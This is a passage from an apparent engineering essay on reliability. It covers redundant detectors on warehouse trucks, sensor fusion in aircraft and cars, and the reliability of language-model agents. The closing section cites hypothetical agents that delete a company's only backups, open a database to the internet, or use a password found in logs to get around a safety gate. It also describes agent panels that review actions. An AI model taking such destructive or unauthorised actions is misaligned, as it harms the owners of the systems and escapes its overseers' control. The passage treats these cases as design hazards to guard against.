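| Model that wrote the code (Nogueira and colleagues) | Share of possible gain, three versions | 27% | 44% |
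| Programming language (Nogueira and colleagues) | Share of possible gain, three versions | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt (Nogueira and colleagues) | Share of possible gain, three versions | 41% | 44% |
| Agent system (Ron and colleagues) | Comparable pairs with identical failures | 65% | 55% |

Using a different model or architecture helped most consistently. Changing the agent system, which usually also changed the vendor, helped less, and changing the prompt made little difference. None of these experiments varied the training data alone, although differences in data may well matter for a detector trained on too few images of crouching people.

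### Deciding whether to add a version

Before adding a second network to the truck, the designer should measure how often the two fail together by running the second network on encounters in which the first missed somebody. The first misses 1 person in 1,000, so for the pair to meet the target of 1 in 100,000, the second may miss at most 1 in 100 of those people. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 such encounters without a miss by the second network. At one a day, that is 300 days, as long as testing the pair directly. A high rate of joint failure would show up much sooner. If the second network misses a tenth of the people the first one misses, the test has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one joint miss within 30 days. As before, the encounters must be new to the second network, and retraining either network restarts the count.

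The next comparison is with a single version that has received the same total effort, since versions that share a fixed budget are each less reliable. For an ordinary program, the single version may well be more reliable, because enough testing and repair can remove all its faults. For the truck's network, however, suppose the team instead spends the money on training pictures of crouching people, and the network's misses among them fall from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500. It would still miss about 540 people per million, because it misses standing people as often as before. Even the same-process pair, with about 10 joint misses per million, would be far better.

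The voter can also fail. If it fails on 1 demand in 100,000, it uses up the truck's whole allowance even if the networks never fail together. A rule that brakes when any of three networks reports a person has only eight possible combinations of inputs, so engineers can test them all. A voter that compares positions is more complicated. Nagao and Machida treated two boxes in a picture as the same object only if their shared area was at least half of the total area they covered. Under such a rule, two networks can both detect a worker but draw their boxes so differently that the voter counts them as different objects. The voter also needs a rule for what happens when a network is late. A truck moving at two metres per second gets 20 centimetres closer to the person for every tenth of a second the voter waits.

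## Choosing how many sensors to rely on

Every program in a voting system depends on the sensor readings. Removing a sensor leaves fewer parts that can break and no second reading to reconcile with the first, but it also removes a way to notice that the remaining sensor is wrong. Aircraft and cars in service provide some evidence about which effect matters more.

### Two aircraft with faulty readings

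The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed the reliance on a single sensor among the contributing factors. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS again responded to a false reading, as Ethiopia's investigators confirmed in their 2022 final report. The two crashes killed 346 people.

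Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors' readings and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. Two readings aren't enough to identify the faulty sensor, but the software doesn't need to identify it because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. The drawback is that MCAS is unavailable whenever either sensor fails.

An Airbus A330 had more redundancy and still briefly went out of control. Three units each measured its angle of attack, speed and other quantities. During Qantas flight 72 in October 2008, one unit sent brief false values, or spikes, while the other two worked normally. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, explains how the spikes got past the flight computers' checks. The computers normally used the average of the first two units' values. If either value deviated from those of the other two units,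 the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but not for several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The computers twice pitched the aircraft down, injuring at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously.

Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had all failed to reveal the weakness. A simpler rule would have been to take the middle of the three values. For readings of 2, 3 and 50 degrees, the average is over 18, but the middle value is 3. An error in a single unit cannot push the middle value outside the range of the two good readings.

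The accident is a reason to simplify the software that combines the sensor readings, but it gives little reason to remove sensors. An aircraft with only the faulty unit would have had no other readings to compare the spikes with. The ATSB found that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the weakness had caused a pitch-down, a rate that the certification rules allowed.

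### What cameras, radar and lidar measure

The three units on the A330 measured the same quantities in the same way. Cars can use more diverse sensors, because cameras, radar and lidar work on different principles.

| Sensor | What it measures | What it does well | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light arriving from the scene | Colours, signs, lane markings and shapes | Glare, darkness, low contrast, fog, dust, a dirty lens |
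| Radar | Echoes of its own radio waves | Distance and relative speed, even in fog or dust | Stray reflections, coarse detail, confusion between stationary objects |
| Lidar | Echoes of its own laser pulses | Distance and three-dimensional shape, by day or night | Thick fog, dust, heavy rain or snow, surfaces that reflect little light back |

Lidar calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return, which is about 67 billionths of a second for an object 10 metres away. Radar can also measure relative speed directly, because the frequency of an echo changes when the object is getting closer or farther away. A camera measures neither distance nor speed directly, so software has to estimate them from the pictures.

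Cameras and lidars both depend on light, which dust and fog scatter. In a dusty aisle, the truck's camera and lidar may therefore fail together, while a radar would probably still detect that something was there. At night, the lidar complements the camera better than a radar does because it supplies its own light and shows shapes in more detail.

### How fusion handles disagreement

Sensor fusion combines several sensors' readings into one description of the surroundings. The software first corrects for differences in the sensors' positions and reading times. It then decides which readings belong to the same object and combines them.

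Suppose two sensors measure the same distance as x₁ and x₂, with independent errors of typical size σ₁ and σ₂. The most precise weighted average is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If the truck's lidar measures a person at 10 metres, give or take 0.1, and the camera measures them at 12 metres, give or take 1, a weighted average gives the lidar a hundred times the weight. The result is 10.02 metres, so the camera's poor estimate does almost no harm. But if the lidar measured a pallet at 10 metres and the camera measured a person beside it at 8, the same average places the person almost two metres too far away. Matching readings to the right objects is therefore often more critical than averaging them.

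Averaging doesn't help when only one sensor reports anything. Suppose the truck's camera misses 1 person in 1,000 and causes 5 needless stops a day across the fleet, while a lidar check misses 1 in 100 and causes 20. If their errors are independent, the rates of missed people and needless stops depend almost entirely on what the truck does when the two disagree.

| Rule | People missed per day | Needless stops per day |
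|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1 | 5 |
| Brake if either sensor reports something | 0.01 | 25 |
| Brake only if both do | 11 | Almost none |

With the first fusion rule, the fleet just meets its target of one miss in a hundred days. With the second, adding a sensor makes the trucks eleven times worse at stopping for people. The right rule depends on which action is safe. MCAS should do nothing when its sensors disagree, whereas the truck should brake.

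A designer can also let a neural network that receives all the sensors' data at once determine how much weight to give each sensor. It may learn to rely on radar in fog if its training data include enough fog. But engineers can no longer read the rule for resolving disagreements between sensors, and a fault in one sensor may change how the network uses data from the others.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

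Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and later dropped their ultrasonic sensors too. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued in 2021 that cameras are far more precise than radar, so when the two disagree it is better to improve the cameras than to fuse them. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* that he has also called lidar and radar a "crutch" and a "fool's errand".

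This is a reasonable argument against a poor second sensor. Many car radars measure height badly, so they can't easily distinguish a bridge over the road from a lorry that has stopped on it. If the fusion software acts on such a radar's echoes from stationary objects, the car brakes for bridges. If it ignores those echoes, the radar doesn't help with the stopped lorry. Removing the radar may then reduce safety only slightly, and the engineers can work on the cameras instead.

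The argument is weaker when the second sensor is good, and Musk may have agreed. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in the electric-car publication Electrek, reports that he conceded in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He maintained at the time that no satisfactory radar was available.

Complaints to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about "phantom braking" rose after Tesla removed the radar, though removing it should have reduced needless braking if conflicts between radar and cameras had been the main cause. The rise began in November 2021, and complaints reached 314 by mid-February 2022. Drivers typically said their car had suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation*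 (2026), which closed the resulting investigation of 695,000 cars, notes that some of Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" to cameras alone, but it identified no collisions.

The timing suggests that the change caused some of the braking, although NHTSA also found that complaints rose around recalls and news coverage. Tesla updated the software in early 2022, and reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Evidently, tuning can make a camera system brake needlessly much less often. But it can also make the system miss more real obstacles, and the complaints don't show whether that happened.

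Removing the radar also created a new task for the software. A camera blinded by the sun can't detect a stopped car, so the software has to recognize when a camera is blinded. Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" for this when it switched to cameras alone, which made the car's safety depend on another piece of complex software.

### Waymo's case for three kinds of sensor

Waymo's sixth-generation driving system, presented in August 2024, has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. Waymo says their overlapping views reach up to 500 metres, day and night and in a range of weather. Each kind of sensor is meant to compensate where another is weak.

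This suite has 23 sensors, down from 40 in its predecessor (29 cameras, 5 lidars and 6 radars). Waymo says the change reduced the cost without compromising safety. Waymo also simplified its hardware, then, but it did so by removing duplicates and kept all three kinds of sensor. In their experiment with object detectors, Nagao and Machida also got better results from a different architecture than from extra camera views.

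Engineers still have to keep every remaining sensor clean and aligned. If a bump turns a camera by one degree, the software misplaces a person 20 metres ahead by about 35 centimetres, and may then fail to match the person with the lidar's reading. Waymo's low crash rate shows that a company can manage these difficulties, but it doesn't show how much each kind of sensor contributes to that low rate.

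### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

The most direct official evidence about relying on cameras alone comes from NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened that analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA was also examining six more recent incidents.

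In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla started work on an improved detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes.

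These findings are a serious criticism of a system that has to detect poor camera visibility from the camera images themselves, but they don't establish that radar would have prevented the crashes. Radar might well have detected some of the vehicles ahead, since glare and dust hardly affect it, but the software would still have had to prioritize the radar data when the camera images seemed to show an empty road.

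In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, including one about "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted earlier. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) says the document appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone, and asks for the tests, reports and internal messages behind it. The document's content is not public. Playtech's Romanian news article *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case, so the title proves nothing about what Tesla believed.

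The answers to other requests in the same letter may be more informative. NHTSA asked how far away each sensor can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for any performance comparisons between hardware or software configurations, for tests from before and after the change to cameras alone, and about any trade-off between false braking and missed hazards.

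Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and on comparisons between configurations. News reports up to early December mentioned neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

Cameras also work less well in the dark. On 3 October 2026, Musk explained why Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, would run only until 11 p.m., an hour later than before. He said the main problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert considers this a classic weakness of cameras that lidar and radar can handle.

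Musk's statement is good evidence that the cars had difficulty with small, dark animals, because Tesla had a commercial reason to run them later. It is weaker evidence that lidar would solve the problem. With the figures assumed earlier for the truck's lidar, the geometric check is certain to detect an animal 20 centimetres high only within 5 metres. A car's lidar may do much better, but the designer would have to measure how far away it can detect a kitten, not just whether it works in the dark.

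### Why crash rates can't settle the question

A difference between Tesla's and Waymo's crash rates can't be credited to the sensors alone, because the fleets drive on different roads, at different hours and speeds. Such differences can reverse the result. Suppose one warehouse's trucks have only cameras and work mostly in bright aisles, while another's have cameras and lidar and work mostly in a dark loading bay. The camera-only trucks could crash less often even if lidar makes trucks safer in both places.

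| | Misses per million people, bright aisles | Misses per million people, loading bay | Share of people met in the loading bay | Misses per million people overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 500 | 5,500 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Camera and lidar | 250 | 2,500 | 90% | 2,275 |

The trucks with lidar miss at most half as many people in either place, yet their overall rate is more than twice as high.

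Driver supervision makes the comparison even harder. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* reports Tesla's claim that cars using FSD were 4.1 times less likely to crash than manually driven ones over 100 million kilometres on European roads. Drivers' corrections account for an unknown part of that result, as they do for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, whereas Waymo's cars have no driver to correct them.

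Some crash records are also late or incomplete. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting, identified numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. In the poor-visibility investigation, NHTSA concluded that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn about such crashes.

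Individual crashes can be just as hard to interpret. In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that the cameras' limitations contributed to the crash.

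### Removing one sensor and replaying the same scenes

A fair comparison changes only the sensors. Engineers can record many encounters with every sensor running, then process the same recordings with and without one of them. They should retrain the software for each arrangement, because a network trained with radar may do badly without it. They also need to establish what was really there without relying only on the sensors being compared.

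Suppose the truck's team replays 100,000 encounters. With the camera alone, the software misses 100 people. With a radar added, it detects 60 of those but misses 10 others because the fusion software wrongly relies on the radar, so the total falls to 50. Only the 70 encounters with different results matter to the choice. If the radar made no real difference, each arrangement should do better in about 35 of them. A split as uneven as 60 to 10 would then occur by chance far less than once in a million comparisons, provided the encounters are independent. The ten new misses are the harm to expect from Musk's argument, and the team can use the replay to check whether the benefit outweighs it. The team should count needless stops in the same way.

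*BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of one object-detection system trained with cameras alone, lidar alone and both, using the same recorded drives from Boston and Singapore to test them. The version with both scored highest and the camera-only version scored lowest. The scoring requires an accurate position for each object, which favours lidar, but a car might still brake for an object it locates imprecisely. The result supports combining the sensors to locate objects, but a safety-critical decision needs a count of dangerous misses, with enough recordings from fog, glare and darkness.

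If one version would have braked a second earlier than the recorded truck did, the rest of the replay no longer shows what that version's sensors would have measured. The team can continue such cases in a simulator, or drive the truck towards a dummy in a dark or dusty aisle, first with all the sensors on and then with one switched off.

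## Building reliable systems from language-model agents

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and uses the model's output to choose its next action. If the output is a request to read a file, the program reads the file, adds the contents to the model's input, and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit on time or cost. Developers call the available actions, such as searching files, running commands or sending data, the agent's tools.

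Suppose the warehouse uses an agent at night to maintain the trucks' map. The agent reads the day's logs, finds aisles where trucks braked needlessly, changes the speed limits there, tries the new map in a simulator and sends it to all twenty trucks. The agent never drives a truck, but a bad map could make every truck pass the ends of shelves too fast to stop for someone stepping out.

### How errors accumulate

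If a task needs every one of its steps, the steps are in series, like the camera, computer and brakes of the truck. When each step succeeds with probability p, all n of them succeed with probability

P = pⁿ

If an agent succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time, it completes a 10-step task 90 percent of the time but a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time. To complete the 100-step task 90 percent of the time, it must succeed at each step with probability 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.9 percent.

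The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never recovers from an error. If the agent notices and corrects half of its errors, only 1 step in 200 leaves an uncorrected error, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 61 percent. If it corrects nine out of ten, the rate rises to 90 percent, the same as if each step failed one-tenth as often.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) examined records of failed attempts and found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating an action that hadn't worked, though they still struggled in settings without clear feedback. The warehouse agent will probably notice if the simulator rejects its map. But if it misreads aisle 14 as aisle 4 in the logs, it can carry out every later step perfectly on the wrong aisle. The later steps don't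 fail independently, because they all depend on that early mistake.

### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how an agent's success depends on task length. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines length as the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. METR fits a curve relating success rate to task length, using the agent's results on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

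On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. These estimates depend partly on the choice of tasks. When METR changed to a larger set, its estimate of the 50 percent horizon rose by 11 percent for Opus 4.5 and by 55 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 (METR 2026).

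METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a press report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He gives no success rate for tasks of that length, and a designer can't tell how dependable the agents are without one.

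The tasks also favour work that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff found useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the 80 percent horizon on real research tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

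### What a constant failure rate predicts

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents succeed less often on longer tasks because they have a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, perhaps because a task consists of many small parts that must all succeed. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the agent's chance of success. An agent that completes half of its day-long tasks would complete a quarter of its two-day tasks.

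This model predicts the horizon T for any success rate p from the 50 percent horizon:

T(p) = T(50%) × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The factor is 0.32 for 80 percent. The table compares this prediction with METR's estimates. The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays the pair of estimates for GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
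| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

The prediction is reasonably close for the oldest model, but more than three times too long for Opus 4.5. The estimation method may explain part of this difference. METR reads both horizons off one curve with only two parameters, so results on long tasks also affect the 80 percent horizon. METR (2026) acknowledges that an agent's 80 percent horizon can fall merely because the agent has improved on tasks it completes 20 percent of the time.

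Ord withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task, and found that it fell for every model. On this reading, an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. Ord was still puzzled by Opus 4.5's unusually wide gap, because its estimated failure rate fell about as fast as other models' did.

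### How easy and hard tasks can produce the gap

The failure rate can also appear to fall even when it is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 24 minutes on the hardest third of tasks and 11.6 hours on the rest. On tasks that take a person 27 minutes, it fails 54 percent of the hard ones and less than 3 percent of the easier ones, or 20 percent overall. On tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes, it fails nearly all the hard ones and a quarter of the easier ones, or 50 percent overall. This hypothetical agent therefore has the same 80 percent and 50 percent time horizons as Opus 4.5.

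METR's repeated attempts show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in how reliably a model completes them. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. METR normally makes six attempts per task. If GPT-5 had a 50 percent chance of success on every task, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3 percent of tasks.

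OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the company's own work. It estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. If the chance of failure per hour of task length had been the same for all tasks, doubling the length would have reduced the success rate from 46 percent to about 21. Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but on only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

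Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's fitted curve alone can't show whether the failure rate falls within a task. Under certain assumptions, repeated attempts can help to determine this. If the rate is constant within each task, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. They should both succeed less often than that if the rate falls during the task, and more often if it rises.

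Zhao found no model whose pairs did clearly worse. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the pairs did better, which suggests a rising failure rate. In the newer data, the pairs did better for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed. The results also assume that the attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and neither assumption can be confirmed from the data. The failure rate may also seem to rise only because, as tasks get longer, their difficulty for agents grows faster than the time people need to complete them.

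The time a task takes humans is a loose measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. A small improvement in an agent can therefore change its 80 percent horizon a lot within that range, which includes Opus 4.5's horizon of 27 minutes.

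A designer needs to know which explanation is right because it determines whether retrying will help. Suppose an agent fails half the time and a reliable test detects each failure. If the agent has an even chance of success on every attempt at every task, a second attempt raises the success rate to 75 percent. If it can never do a particular half of the tasks, retrying doesn't help, and the designer should find out which tasks those are and give them to someone else.

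None of these models gives a trustworthy 99 percent horizon. If the failure rate were constant, it would be about a seventieth of the 50 percent horizon, or four minutes for Opus 4.5. Ord notes that the Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's curve but gives a 99 percent horizon only a twentieth as long. METR doesn't report this horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short. The trucks have to stop for 99.999 percent of people, and by the constant-rate formula, Opus 4.5 would be that reliable only on tasks that take a person a quarter of a second.

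### Accuracy and consistency

Tests of agents usually report accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) proposes also measuring reliability, including how consistent an agent's outcomes are when it repeats a task.

Two agents can have the same accuracy but very different consistency. Suppose one always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, while the other fails at random on one attempt in ten at any task. Both are 90 percent accurate. If they attempt each task five times, the first agent succeeds every time on 90 percent of the tasks, the second on only 59 percent. The first is easier to use safely because testers can discover which tasks it fails on, though the second benefits more from voting or another attempt.

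Some developers now publish figures for repeated attempts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Its accuracy on single attempts could be anywhere from 62.5 percent, if it always failed on the other questions, to 92.5 percent, if it answered each of those correctly four times out of five. A designer should therefore ask for both the single-attempt and the five-attempt figures.

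Consistency is easy to miscalculate, and readers found a mistake in an earlier version of the calculation by Rabanser and colleagues. One way to get it wrong is to square the observed success rate. If an agent succeeds in three of six attempts, squaring gives a 25 percent chance that two attempts both succeed. But the six attempts form 15 pairs, and both attempts succeed in only three of them, or 20 percent.

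### One agent or several

Many developers divide a task among several agents, each with its own instructions. In the warehouse, one agent could analyse the logs, a second could edit the map and a third could run the simulator. Each agent has a smaller task, but also has to interpret the previous agent's output correctly.

Suppose a single agent completes the whole job 90 percent of the time, while the three specialised agents each have a 97 percent success rate and each of the two handovers has a 98 percent success rate. Together, the three agents succeed with probability 0.97³ × 0.98², or 88 percent, slightly below the single agent. A fourth agent that reviews the result and gets half of the failures corrected would raise this to 94 percent. The same reviewer would raise the single agent to 95 percent, so the benefit comes from the review rather than from dividing the work.

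In 2025, Cemri and colleagues studied how such systems fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they collected more than 1,600 annotated records of seven popular multi-agent frameworks at work and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each group's share of the failures, but it describes only about 200 records, possibly from an earlier stage of the study.

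| Group | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Ambiguous instructions or badly defined roles | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Agents misunderstand each other or pursue conflicting aims | 36.9% |
| Verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 21.3% |

More than a third of these failures were of a kind that occurs only in systems with several agents, because a single agent has no other agent to misunderstand. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all the failures, because even capable agents fail when they are badly organised. However, the shares show only how the failures were distributed, not how often the systems failed or whether a single agent would have failed less often.

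*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents: working independently, working under central direction, communicating directly with one another, or using a mixture of these. It tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. It found that the best arrangement depends on the structure of the task and that coordination that doesn't suit the task makes performance worse.

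*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites another comparison, by Xu and others, in which single agents with the same tools and information as groups often did as well or better, at much lower cost. It also cites research on agents that debate an answer, where pressure to agree can silence a correct minority. A designer who wants several opinions should therefore collect them before the agents see one another's.

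The amount of processing required can limit the number of agents, even where more would help. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how much text the models processed while building web applications. The amount per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose when there were more. The study didn't measure reliability.

For the warehouse, it makes sense to let twenty agents each read one truck's logs, because none of them needs to know what the others found. A single agent should then edit the map, since raising the limit in one aisle affects how many trucks arrive in the next.

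### Voting on a million small steps

The best evidence for using many parts comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). If a model got 1 move in 1,000 wrong, it would make about a thousand errors.

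Meyerson and colleagues treated every move as a separate task and called the model repeatedly on each one, choosing the answer by vote. Even when they simply accepted the first answer to receive three votes, the system completed all the moves without error. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, although a few moves needed many more rounds than the rest.

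A calculation shows why three votes can be enough. Let p be the chance that one call is wrong, and assume the worst case, in which wrong answers always agree with each other. If the calls fail independently, a wrong answer collects three votes before the right one with a probability of about

10 × p³

If p is 1 in 1,000, that is 1 in 100 million. Over the whole puzzle, the expected number of errors is about 0.01, so the system has a 99 percent chance of making none. If p is 1 in 100, the system would make about ten errors on average, and the designer would have to require more votes.

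As with separately written programs, more votes don't correct errors that the calls share. If most calls gave the same wrong answer on 1 move in 100,000, the system would again make about ten errors. In this experiment, the errors varied enough that the right answer won every vote.

Several properties of the puzzle make this possible. It divides into tiny steps, and an agent can choose the next move from the current position of the disks alone. Each position on the shortest path has exactly one best move, so a program can count votes by comparing answers. The vote can also finish before any move is carried out.

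Many tasks lack these properties. METR chooses tasks that people can't easily split into independent pieces, and it would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. Ten agents may propose ten different repairs, several of which would work, and voting can't choose among them because each has only one vote. If the plan that divides the task into steps is wrong, the agents can also fail despite voting correctly on every step.

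A conventional program of a few lines also solves the Tower of Hanoi without errors. The experiment shows that voting can make very long chains of model calls reliable, but when every step follows a known rule, the simple program is the better component. Voting is most useful when the steps are small and separate but nobody can write the rule. The warehouse agent could use voting to decide whether the driver's view in the recording was really clear at each of a few hundred logged stops, but it couldn't use voting in the same way to decide how to redesign the traffic in an aisle.

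### Fixed rules before irreversible actions

An agent that often fails can still be safe if its failures do no harm, like the truck that always brakes when its camera breaks. Most of the warehouse agent's steps, such as reading a log or running a simulation, are harmless because they change nothing in the outside world, but one step, sending the map to the trucks, is dangerous.

A designer can place a gate before that step, a short conventional program that checks each proposed action against fixed rules. As in the Simplex architecture, a simple, testable component decides whether to accept what the complex one proposes. The gate could reject any map that lets trucks exceed 2.8 metres per second at the end of a shelf, the speed from which a truck on a dry floor can still stop for someone 3 metres ahead. It could also reject a map that changes more than five aisles in one night. The gate doesn't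 protect anyone if the agent can reach the trucks another way, such as with a password it finds in a log.

Fixed rules can't determine whether an action makes sense in its circumstances. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to free space on a full backup disk. The agent finds a folder named "active", assumes it holds unfinished backups, and deletes the contents. But the folder holds the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The agent has permission to delete files there and the command is correctly written, so a gate that checks only those two things allows the deletion.

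In another of their examples, an agent responds to a connection fault by opening a database to the whole internet. This is a weaker argument against fixed rules, because engineers can forbid that action in all circumstances. They could also have protected the backups by requiring a second copy before any deletion. The main difficulty with fixed rules is that somebody has to think of each danger beforehand. The warehouse agent might wrongly conclude from the logs that a passage between two shelves is closed, and remove it from the map. The map then shows one long shelf with no end in the middle, so a limit of 4 metres per second passes the gate even though people still step out of the passage.

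He and Yu propose that a panel of other agents should judge each action before a gate executes it. The panel's members use different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some can veto an action. On 500 scenarios that He and Yu constructed, a single reviewing agent approved 18.5 percent of the unsafe actions, while the panel approved 0.3 percent and typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds. These figures are promising for catching mistakes that no rule covers. But He and Yu were testing their own system, and they left ambiguous scenarios out of the safety results, although ambiguity misled the agent with the backups. The panel is also far more complex than a fixed rule, so it should be allowed to block actions that the rules permit, but never to permit actions that they forbid.

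People can review actions too, but He and Yu warn that someone who sees dozens of harmless requests an hour starts to approve them carelessly. A gate can reduce the load by sending reviewers only the actions that are hard to undo. If the warehouse agent takes a hundred steps a night and only one, sending out a map, is hard to undo, the supervisor has one decision to make in the morning, before the trucks start.

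Some actions can be made reversible, so the gate has less to check. Instead of deleting backups, the gate could move them to a store that keeps them for thirty days, so that people have time to notice a mistake. The trucks can keep the previous map and return to it on command, but the new map still has to be checked before they use it, because restoring the old one can't undo an injury if a truck hits someone on the first morning.

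## Judging whether the finished design meets its requirement

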